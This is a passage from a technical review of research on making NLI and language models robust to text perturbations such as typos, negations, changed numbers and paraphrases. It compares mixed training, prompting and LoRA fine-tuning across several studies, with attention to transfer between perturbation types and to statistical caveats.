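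Most of that improvement came from one of the six, COPA-NLI, where accuracy rose by 7.5 points, which accounts for 86% of the average gain. Choosing examples that the model had got wrong didn't improve the average, probably because 54% of a sample of them were mislabeled, compared with 24% of the uncertain ones and 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs. Automatically perturbed hypotheses also have many wrong labels, so selecting the hardest ones could make an inoculation set worse.

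### Consistency losses and weight averaging

A consistency loss penalises a model for giving different predictions on an original example and its perturbed copy. It suits typos and paraphrases, on which mixed training did not improve performance. It would do harm on negations and changed numbers or locations, where the prediction often should change, so a developer would have to apply it to only part of the training mix. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 study that combined a consistency loss with augmented data, but its task was slot filling (extracting details such as dates from a user's request).

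Weight averaging combines the models from before and after inoculation:

θ = (1 − *a*)θ_before + *a*θ_after

A developer could try several values of *a* between 0 and 1 and choose the one that best balances clean and challenge accuracy, without further training. The INFOTABS specialists would be convenient models for testing this because they all start from the same baseline.

It isn't clear whether anyone has tested either method during NLI inoculation. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) measured MultiNLI and HANS accuracy along the line between the weights of two fine-tuned models, but the models came from separate training runs on MultiNLI, not from one model before and after inoculation.

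## Perturbations left out of training

Mixed training needs examples of every perturbation, but a developer can't anticipate every change users will make to a text. It would help if training on some perturbations protected a model against others. Joshi and He's results on unseen types of counterfactual edit depended heavily on the sample. Gupta and colleagues looked for such protection on INFOTABS by leaving some of the five perturbations out of the training mix, and by testing models trained on all five on a new perturbation.

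### Training on two or three of the five

One of the two smaller mixes contained the three label-changing perturbations: negation, number and location. The other contained character errors and the number perturbation. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 500 examples per set. The perturbations each model trained on are in bold.

| Trained on | Alpha-1 | Character | Negation | Number | Location | Paraphrase |
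|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.7 | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Negation, number, location | 58.0 | 47.8 | **68.0** | **86.0** | **84.1** | 53.9 |
| Number only | 62.1 | 47.3 | 49.6 | **85.4** | 83.0 | 57.6 |
| Character, number | 70.9 | **57.0** | 46.7 | **84.1** | 77.7 | 64.4 |
| All five | 72.6 | **57.0** | **66.1** | **82.0** | **80.5** | **65.6** |

Training on the three label-changing perturbations lowered accuracy on the other two, by 9.5 points on character errors and 13.2 on paraphrases. The losses grew with more training data. With 100 examples per set, the model still scored 59.6% on paraphrases and 63.6% on alpha-1. Yet the mean gain over all five perturbations was higher with 500 examples per set (+6.2) than with 100 (+5.1), because larger gains on the trained perturbations outweighed the larger losses on the others. A developer who looked only at this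 average would choose the model that did worse on the two untrained perturbations.

The mix of character errors and numbers did better on the perturbations left out of its training. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points on locations, stayed flat on negations and fell by 2.7 points on paraphrases. The gain on locations evidently came from the number examples, since the number specialist had gained more, 12.8 points. Averaged over the three missing perturbations, the mix gained 1.5 points and the number specialist 2.0. Adding character errors therefore reduced both the gains and the losses from number training, without improving the average.

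### Why misspelt examples may protect clean accuracy

The character examples helped most on clean data. Number training alone lowered alpha-1 accuracy by 10.7 points, and character training alone raised it by 2.6. If the two effects added up, training on the mix would have lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, but it lowered it by only 1.8.

The labels could account for this, since the character set probably contains entailments, which the number set may lack. Suppose two-thirds of the number examples are contradictions and the rest are neutral, while the character set has equal numbers of each label. The combined set is then one-half contradiction, one-third neutral and one-sixth entailment, so answering "contradiction" to anything unusual would be correct less often. If part of the number specialist's gain on locations came from that strategy, this would also explain why the gain shrank.

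Alternatively, misspelt hypotheses may be similar enough to ordinary ones to maintain the model's performance on its original task, whatever their labels. Mixing the number set with misspelt examples that include no entailments would help separate these explanations. If clean accuracy still held up, the missing entailments could not be the full explanation.

The protection may also be weaker than the alpha-1 result suggests. Adding the character examples recovered 83% of the number specialist's loss on alpha-1, but only 59% on alpha-2 and 56% on alpha-3. Possible overlap between the training examples and alpha-1 could have inflated the 83% figure. On alpha-3, the model trained on the mix still scored 4.3 points below the baseline.

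### Choosing a subset from the transfer table

Gupta and colleagues propose using the transfer table to decide which perturbations to train on. A developer would train on all the perturbations that conflict with each other, but only a sample of those that help each other. Given their results, this might mean training on negation, either number or location, and either character or paraphrase.

They didn't test such a subset. Their first mix had no label-preserving perturbation, and their second had no negation. They also chose character and number as a positively correlated pair, but the transfer table doesn't support that correlation.

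Their two experiments do provide a check on how well the transfer table predicts the effect of a mix. The simplest prediction adds up the effects of the specialists, in percentage points:

| Mix | Tested on | Sum of specialists' effects | Actual effect of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, number, location | Alpha-1 | −33.4 | −14.7 |
| Negation, number, location | Character | −24.4 | −9.5 |
| Negation, number, location | Paraphrase | −27.8 | −13.2 |
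| Character, number | Alpha-1 | −8.1 | −1.8 |
| Character, number | Negation | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Character, number | Location | +8.6 | +7.5 |
| Character, number | Paraphrase | −8.3 | −2.7 |

The sums have the right direction in every row, though both figures for negation are practically zero. Their size is about right only for negation and location, and they overstate every substantial loss by a factor of two or more. For the label-changing mix, this is probably because the losses overlap. If number training has already made a model answer "contradiction" too often, location training can't cause all of the same errors again.

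The larger problem is that building the table requires training and test examples of every perturbation and a separate model for each. For INFOTABS, that meant 2,500 training examples, 5,000 test examples and five rounds of fine-tuning. A developer who has all the examples can train on the full mix in one more round, and the full mix had a mean gain of 8.5 points, compared with 6.2 and 4.3 for the two subsets.

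The subsets did no better than the full mix when the amount of training data was the same. With 1,500 examples in total, the label-changing mix gained 6.2 points and the full mix gained 7.0. With 1,000 examples, the mix of character and number perturbations gained 4.3 points and the full mix gained 6.7.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the initial computation required, and they say that the best subset "remains elusive". Building a transfer table takes less computation than trying every combination, which would require 31 rounds of fine-tuning for five perturbations and 1,023 for ten. But the table would save computation only if one built for one model or dataset also held for others, and their experiments with a single encoder don't show that it would.

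### Swapped words

To test the models trained on all five original perturbations against a new one, Gupta and colleagues wrote about 100 hypotheses with words swapped, such as "Josh Groban was inside born of the U.S." The three labels were nearly equally common. The researchers favoured swapping long words that were close together, did not swap proper nouns, and checked that the sentences were still intelligible.

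| Training examples per perturbation | Accuracy on swapped words |
|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 79% |
| 100 | 73.4% |
| 200 | 73.2% |
| 300 | 71.6% |
| 400 | 74.0% |
| 500 | 74.6% |

Every mixed model scored below the baseline on unseen perturbations, by 4.4 to 7.4 points. The paper concludes that mixed training with more examples makes a model more robust to these perturbations. Accuracy was 1.2 points higher with 500 examples per set than with 100, but on a test this small that is a difference of about one hypothesis.

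The test doesn't establish a loss either. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 6 points if their errors are independent. The test would need nearly 600 questions for a 5-point difference to reach two standard errors.

Swapped words were also a poor test of whether the training protects against perturbations left out of it. The baseline scored 79% on them and 72.7% on alpha-1, so there was no sign of a weakness for the training to fix. A better test would use a new perturbation that clearly lowers the baseline's accuracy.

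### New numbers and sentence structures

Test examples can also present a familiar kind of problem in an unfamiliar form. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI and then inoculated it on one kind of inference at a time, controlling how the test examples differed from the training examples.

One kind involved comparing quantities. For example, the statement that a marriage lasted more than 7 years entails that it lasted more than 2, contradicts the claim that it lasted less than 5, and is neutral on whether it lasted 8. The researchers turned MultiNLI sentences into templates and had crowdworkers supply alternative phrases for each slot, which let them generate hundreds of thousands of pairs.

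Before inoculation, BERT scored 39.8% on these pairs and almost never predicted "neutral". After about 10,000 examples, it appeared to have learned the task, although its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by up to 6.5%. By Liu and colleagues' criterion, the model was capable of the task, but its original training data lacked suitable examples.

Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it, using the same sentence templates, on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Accuracy on the new ranges levelled off below 70%, even after 20,000 training examples, while accuracy on the original range was much higher. Numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 gave nearly the same results as those from 200 to 299.

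The researchers suggest that BERT had mostly memorised which number in a pair was larger. That would have been easy, because the training range contains only 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 examples would show each pair about 50 times on average. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from cases that need no arithmetic, such as two different exact numbers, which always contradict each other.

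The other kind of inference was the dative alternation, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". To make contradictions, Rozen and colleagues removed the thing given, so lending Italy some land became lending Italy. BERT at first labelled nearly every pair an entailment and got 2% of the contradictions right. After training on 4,000 examples, it got about 90% of the contradictions right, and its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 2%.

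What BERT learned about datives carried over well to new verbs, but less well to more complex sentences. It did worse on long, deeply nested sentences when trained on short, simple ones than when trained on complex ones. Training on complex sentences also worked well for simple ones. For comparing quantities, sentence complexity made little difference once there were enough examples, with a gap of at most 3.2 points after 3,000. The variety a training set needs therefore depends on the inference, with many different numbers needed for quantities and many different sentence structures for datives.

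### Earlier evidence from machine translation

Machine translation researchers had found a similar one-way pattern two years earlier. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained translation models on one kind of spelling noise and tested them on others, using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. A model trained on French words with all their letters scrambled scored 39.5 on words with two neighbouring letters swapped, but a model trained on swaps scored only 2.7 on scrambled words. Training on scrambled words, keyboard typos or real human errors didn't help with the other two, and in French it lowered the scores on both compared with training on clean text. The largest drop was on keyboard typos, from 8.3 to 3.1 after training on scrambled words. A model trained on a mix of all three handled each reasonably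 well.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) improved translation of text with real spelling errors without training on any. They randomly deleted, inserted, replaced and swapped letters in the training data, but left most words intact. On German text full of real misspellings, this raised BLEU from 12.5 to 23.3, and it lowered the score on clean text by only 0.7. When they left deletions out of training, the score on misspelt text was 15.0. Belinkov and Bisk, who hadn't trained on deletions, had found that missing letters made up about a third of a small sample of real German errors, so the synthetic noise resembled some of the real errors. The training made little difference on Reddit posts, which differ from standard text more in vocabulary and style than in spelling.

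In *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*, Bremerman, Ren and May (2022) fine-tuned a multilingual model on natural rewordings that shouldn't change the translation. The model improved on rewordings, including those in languages absent from the fine-tuning data. It improved only slightly on random character errors in Hungarian and Portuguese, and it got worse on noisy Japanese internet text.

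Later work on reading comprehension was more encouraging. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced passages with versions that Wikipedia editors had revised. Training encoders on artificial perturbations made them more robust to these real edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did. But the edits had lowered the encoders' overall scores by less than 2%, which left little room for improvement.

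## Large language models: prompts, fine-tuning and recent robustness tests

A developer can use a prompt to describe a perturbation to a large language model without changing any weights. Gupta and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. Both models are long out of date, but the experiments produced a second table of transfer between the five INFOTABS perturbations, using prompts instead of training sets.

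### Prompts that describe a perturbation

For each perturbation, the models were tested on 300 hypotheses before and after the edit. With a bare description of the NLI task, GPT-3.5 averaged 69.5% on the originals and 57.6% on the perturbed versions. Typos lowered its score by 17 points and negations by 16, but changed numbers lowered it by only 6.

They compared four kinds of prompt:

- **Zero-shot:** describes the task and asks for a one-word answer.
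- **Ordinary worked examples:** adds six unperturbed examples, each with written reasoning that leads to the answer.
- **One perturbation:** describes a single perturbation and gives six worked examples, three perturbed and three ordinary.
- **All five perturbations:** describes every perturbation and gives worked examples of each.

A prompt about one perturbation corresponds to a specialist model, and a prompt about all five corresponds to mixed training. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy on each prompt's own perturbation in bold. The last two columns are averages over the five sets.

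| Prompt | Character | Negation | Number | Location | Paraphrase | Perturbed, average | Original, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.0 | 53.0 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 57.6 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary examples | 63.0 | 69.6 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 64.2 | 72.2 |
| Character | **67.6** | 65.3 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| Negation | 60.3 | **64.6** | 58.0 | 59.6 | 63.3 | 61.2 | 71.6 |
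| Number | 62.3 | 66.3 | **61.0** | 60.6 | 64.3 | 62.9 | 70.2 |
| Location | 62.6 | 63.6 | 61.0 | **59.3** | 64.0 | 62.1 | 71.3 |
| Paraphrase | 59.0 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 61.0 | **67.3** | 63.2 | 73.8 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that explaining even one perturbation prepares the model for others. All five prompts that explain a single perturbation raise the average by 3.6 to 9.5 points over the zero-shot prompt. But the zero-shot prompt also lacks worked examples and does not allow for reasoning, and either difference could explain the gain.

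The ordinary worked examples are a better control, because that prompt also has six examples with reasoning. Only the character prompt scored higher on average. Of the 20 cells that pair a prompt with a perturbation it wasn't written for, 15 are lower than with ordinary examples, 4 are higher and 1 is the same. On average, the prompts didn't help with their own perturbations either, scoring 64.0% in the bold cells compared with 64.2% for ordinary examples. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from seeing worked examples of the task.

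Of the five prompts, the location prompt scored lowest on changed locations. This may be partly because the full description of location changes recommends checking places against maps and official websites. GPT-3.5 could not do that here, and the recommendation conflicts with the instruction to rely on the premise.

### Why the character prompt did better

The character prompt's advantage over ordinary examples was largest on changed locations (8.0 points) and changed numbers (6.7 points). These results don't show clean transfer from typos to other perturbations, because the prompt's description of typos also covers replaced numbers. It tells the model to correct misspelt words but leave a replaced number alone, because the new number may still make sense. A model that "corrected" a changed number to match the table would label a false statement true. The warning could prevent that mistake,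 and perhaps the same mistake with place names.

The prompt also lowered accuracy on the original hypotheses by 4.1 points compared with ordinary examples, and this drop accounts for part of the narrower gap between original and perturbed text.

Sampling error is another concern. A score in this range on 300 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and an average over all five sets has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the two prompts' errors are independent, the character prompt's 2.9-point lead over ordinary examples is about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference.

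The lead didn't reappear with the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which Gupta and colleagues tested only on the perturbation that each prompt described:

| Perturbation | Zero-shot | Ordinary examples | Matching prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 54.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| Negation | 51.6 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Number | 49.6 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| Location | 57.0 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| Paraphrase | 54.3 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
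| Average | 53.3 | 62.7 | 60.7 |

The prompt about typos, the best one for GPT-3.5, left LLaMA-2 10 points worse on typos than ordinary examples did.

Fine-tuning RoBERTa on numbers or locations lowered its accuracy on typos by about 10 points, but the GPT-3.5 prompts about numbers and locations scored within a point of ordinary examples on typos. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause catastrophic forgetting, and a bad prompt is easy to replace.

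### One prompt for all five, and fine-tuning

Two versions of the prompt covered all five perturbations. For GPT-3.5, one had long descriptions and ten worked examples, and the other had short descriptions and fifteen examples. The corresponding prompts for LLaMA-2, this time the 13-billion-parameter version, had eight and eleven examples. Both versions improved both models, and the one with more examples worked better.

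Gupta and colleagues infer that additional examples are more useful than detailed descriptions. This is a sensible conclusion for prompts of limited length, where including more of one leaves less room for the other. But their result doesn't show that the examples need to contain perturbations. A prompt with fifteen ordinary worked examples would have tested that, and the results for single perturbations suggest it would have been competitive.

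Fine-tuning on a label-balanced mix of 300 examples, with 50 of each perturbation and 50 unperturbed hypotheses, improved GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B on the perturbed sets. It didn't improve Flan-T5-Large, a much smaller model that its developers had already trained on NLI.

The baseline was again zero-shot prompting. GPT-3.5's fine-tuning examples included a long system prompt describing all five perturbations, so its gain may come partly from the prompt. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on 300 ordinary hypotheses would have shown how much the perturbed examples contributed. None of the large models was trained on only one perturbation, so this experiment doesn't test transfer between perturbations.

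### The changes that still hurt newer models

*Brittlebench* (2026), from researchers at Meta and two universities, shows which perturbations remain a problem. The researchers altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. They tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, as well as open-weight models. They grouped the changes into four types:

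- **Word-level:** typos, split or merged words, extra spaces and deleted function words.
- **Padding:** spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the question.
- **Augmentation:** added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- **Paraphrase:** rewordings by GPT-4o.

The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points. For each benchmark, the researchers took the drop from the most harmful change in the group, then averaged these drops over the six benchmarks.

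| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical change does less damage. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by only about 2%, even though each word had a 50% chance of a typo. GPT-5 might also do better with more reasoning.

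Paraphrases did little harm to most of the models, possibly because GPT-4o rewrites questions in a standard style that other language models handle well. Human paraphrases might be harder.

Applying two perturbations in succession to MMLU questions lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, much more than applying one, and the order of the two edits affected the result. Gupta and colleagues had proposed testing such combinations but hadn't done so. A transfer table with one perturbation per column can't predict the effect of combining them.

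Written reasoning helped only a little, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss on the three most harmful word-level changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points, or by about 15% (the paper gives 17%, which is the difference divided by the smaller loss).

### Changes in accuracy that cancel out

A small average loss can hide many changed answers, because some go from wrong to right. To measure this, the researchers split the variance in correctness into two parts. If *p*ᵢ is the share of versions of question *i* that a model answers correctly, then

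total variance = variance of *p*ᵢ across questions + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The first part reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second reflects how much the wording matters. Suppose a model scores 50%. If it gets the same half of the questions right whatever the wording, the first part is 0.25 and the second is zero. If it gets each question right in half of its versions, the values are reversed.

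Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The researchers ran each test once, so these shares also include any randomness in the models' answers. A small average loss can hide changes in individual answers, and so can a near-zero cell in the transfer tables for RoBERTa. Training could have changed few answers, or many in both directions.

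*Brittlebench* tests no NLI dataset and trains no model on perturbed text. All its perturbations are label-preserving. A language model checked 2,400 edited questions and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. The results show that typos can still be a problem, but not whether newer models handle changes that should alter the answer, such as a negation or a different number.

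### What failures under different rewrites have in common

Training on one perturbation would be more likely to help with others if they all caused failures in the same way. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, looked for shared causes of failure in Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They gave each model 500 MMLU questions and six rewrites of each, including some with irrelevant additions and some with rearranged sentences. The analysis covered only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Qwen got 193 of 2,394 rewrites of these questions wrong (8%), and Gemma got 185 of 2,568 wrong (7%).

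They trained a simple classifier to predict these failures from three numbers:

- The margin: how far the correct option's score exceeded its closest rival's on the original question.
- The displacement: how far the rewrite moved the model's internal state at a chosen layer.
- The gain: how much that difference grew or shrank over the following layers.

To test the classifier, Hu and colleagues trained it without one kind of rewrite and a fifth of the questions. They measured AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success. It was 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma. The margin alone gave 0.869 for Qwen, so a large part of the risk depended on how close the model had been to another answer before the rewrite. They had chosen the layers using the same MMLU data, so the scores may be somewhat optimistic. But the classifier was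 also useful for ranking failures on new rewrites of ReClor, a reading and logic dataset.

This suggests that robustness might transfer if training increases a model's margins, which could protect it against many kinds of meaning-preserving change, including some it had never seen. Hu and colleagues didn't test this, because they trained the classifier, not the language models. When an edit changes the correct label, a large margin in favour of the old answer could do harm.

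In Qwen, shifting the output of one attention layer towards its value for the original question repaired 13 of 27 failures on new ReClor questions, while random shifts of the same size repaired none in 108 attempts. The researchers didn't identify a single internal direction that repairs every failure. When they put the answer options in four different orders, 28 of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure did so in only one order, and none caused a failure in all four. They calculated the correction separately for each order, so they didn't test whether a correction from one order would work in another. A model can therefore have a general weakness, such as small margins, even though each failure depends on the details of the input.

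### A transfer table for a small code model

The closest recent counterpart to the INFOTABS experiment is about programming. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, perturbed the English instructions in about 30,000 programming examples at the character level (such as typos), word level (such as synonyms) and sentence level (such as a different tense). They fine-tuned copies of each language model on one level, on a mix of all three or on the unaltered data.

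The table shows results for StarCoderBase-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Each score is the percentage of 161 programming problems that its code solved.

| Fine-tuned on | Unaltered | Character | Word | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Unaltered data | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character changes | 17.9 | **15.6** | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word changes | 17.1 | 14.5 | **16.5** | 16.8 |
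| Sentence changes | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | **20.0** |
| Mix of all three | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

The second row, fine-tuning on unaltered data, is the control that the INFOTABS table lacks, and it reverses the conclusion about transfer. Nearly all the improvement came from fine-tuning on the task. Training on character changes raises the score on word changes by 12.3 points compared with no fine-tuning, but lowers it by 3.2 points compared with the control. The mean effect in the six cells that pair different levels is −1.2 points, and training on word changes didn't improve the score on word changes.

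These differences are small for a test of this size, where 3.2 points is about five problems, so perturbed training probably neither helped nor hurt this model much. The results for individual character changes are similar. Models trained on typos, swapped letters or altered capitals all scored 1.2 to 1.5 points higher than the control on altered capitals, but none beat it on typos or swapped letters.

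The averages over all six models follow much the same pattern. The score on mixed perturbations rose from 6.2% before fine-tuning to 26.3% after training on unaltered data and 26.8% after training on the mix. The score on unaltered problems was one point lower after training on the mix than after training on unaltered data. CodeLlama-7B gained 3.9 points on perturbed problems from the mix, but DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the six, lost 2.8 points.

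Liu, Foundjem and colleagues report a clearer benefit because they judge robustness by relative degradation:

(clean score − perturbed score) / clean score

Relative degradation can improve when clean performance gets worse. For StarCoderBase-1B, training on the mix instead of unaltered data lowered relative degradation from 16.0% to 12.4%, but the score on perturbed problems also fell slightly, from 17.9% to 17.7%. The apparent gain in robustness came entirely from a lower score on unperturbed problems.

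They also varied the share of perturbed examples in the mix and judged 50% to 70% the best compromise between clean scores and relative degradation. The experiment trains on one kind of perturbation and tests on another, but the task is code generation, and none of the perturbations is meant to change the correct answer.

### Robust training with LoRA

Developers often adapt large models with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Each adapted weight matrix becomes

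*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*ᵀ

where *W*₀ is the frozen matrix and *A* and *B* are narrow matrices. For a matrix of 768 by 768, this means training 12,288 numbers at a width of 8, instead of 589,824.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, used LoRA to make summarisation models less sensitive to typos, synonyms and paraphrases. They show the model an original text and a perturbed copy, divide the summary into segments, and measure how far the internal representation of each segment drifts. If *d*ᵤ is the drift of segment *u* and there are *U* segments, the penalty is

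(1/*U*) Σ*d*ᵤ + (1/β) log Σ exp(β*d*ᵤ)

The first term is the average drift, and the second is close to the largest drift when β is large. Suppose four segments don't change and the fifth drifts by 0.5. The average drift is only 0.1, but with β = 20 the second term is about 0.5, so training concentrates on the segment that changed. Another penalty keeps the LoRA correction small, for much the same reason that elastic weight consolidation limits changes to important weights.

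The study compared its new method with SMART, an earlier method that encourages consistent predictions, using a combined score in which lower is better. When BART-base was tested on the same dataset it was trained on, the two methods scored about the same, at 0.197 against 0.182 on CNN/DailyMail news articles and 0.222 each on XSum. The new method did better on unfamiliar data. After training on CNN/DailyMail, it scored 0.194 on biomedical papers, compared with 0.333 for SMART.

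Results for other models were less consistent. With a T5 model on biomedical papers, typos lowered a standard measure of summary quality by 32%, compared with 5% for SMART, although the summaries changed less. The comparison doesn't show which of the two penalties produced the gains, because Li and colleagues did not test each penalty separately, leaving that to future work.

In the tests on unfamiliar data, robustness carries over to new texts, but the three kinds of perturbation stay the same. Li and colleagues suggest that small LoRA corrections may also help with unseen perturbations, but they don't train on one kind and test on another. Their task also isn't NLI. In NLI, the drift penalty, like any consistency loss, would suit only changes that preserve the label.

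### The missing table for NLI

None of these four recent studies contains a full transfer table for a current model on NLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested recent large models on NLI, but the model they trained on perturbed text was RoBERTa. The code experiment's design could settle the main question from INFOTABS, but not with the kinds of edits it used. The large losses in INFOTABS appeared when training on label-changing edits and testing on label-preserving ones, and all four recent studies use only edits that are supposed to leave the answer unchanged.

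The missing experiment would take fairly little compute with LoRA. A researcher could train six small adapters for one large model, five on a single perturbation each and one on the same number of ordinary examples, with the three labels equally common in every training set.
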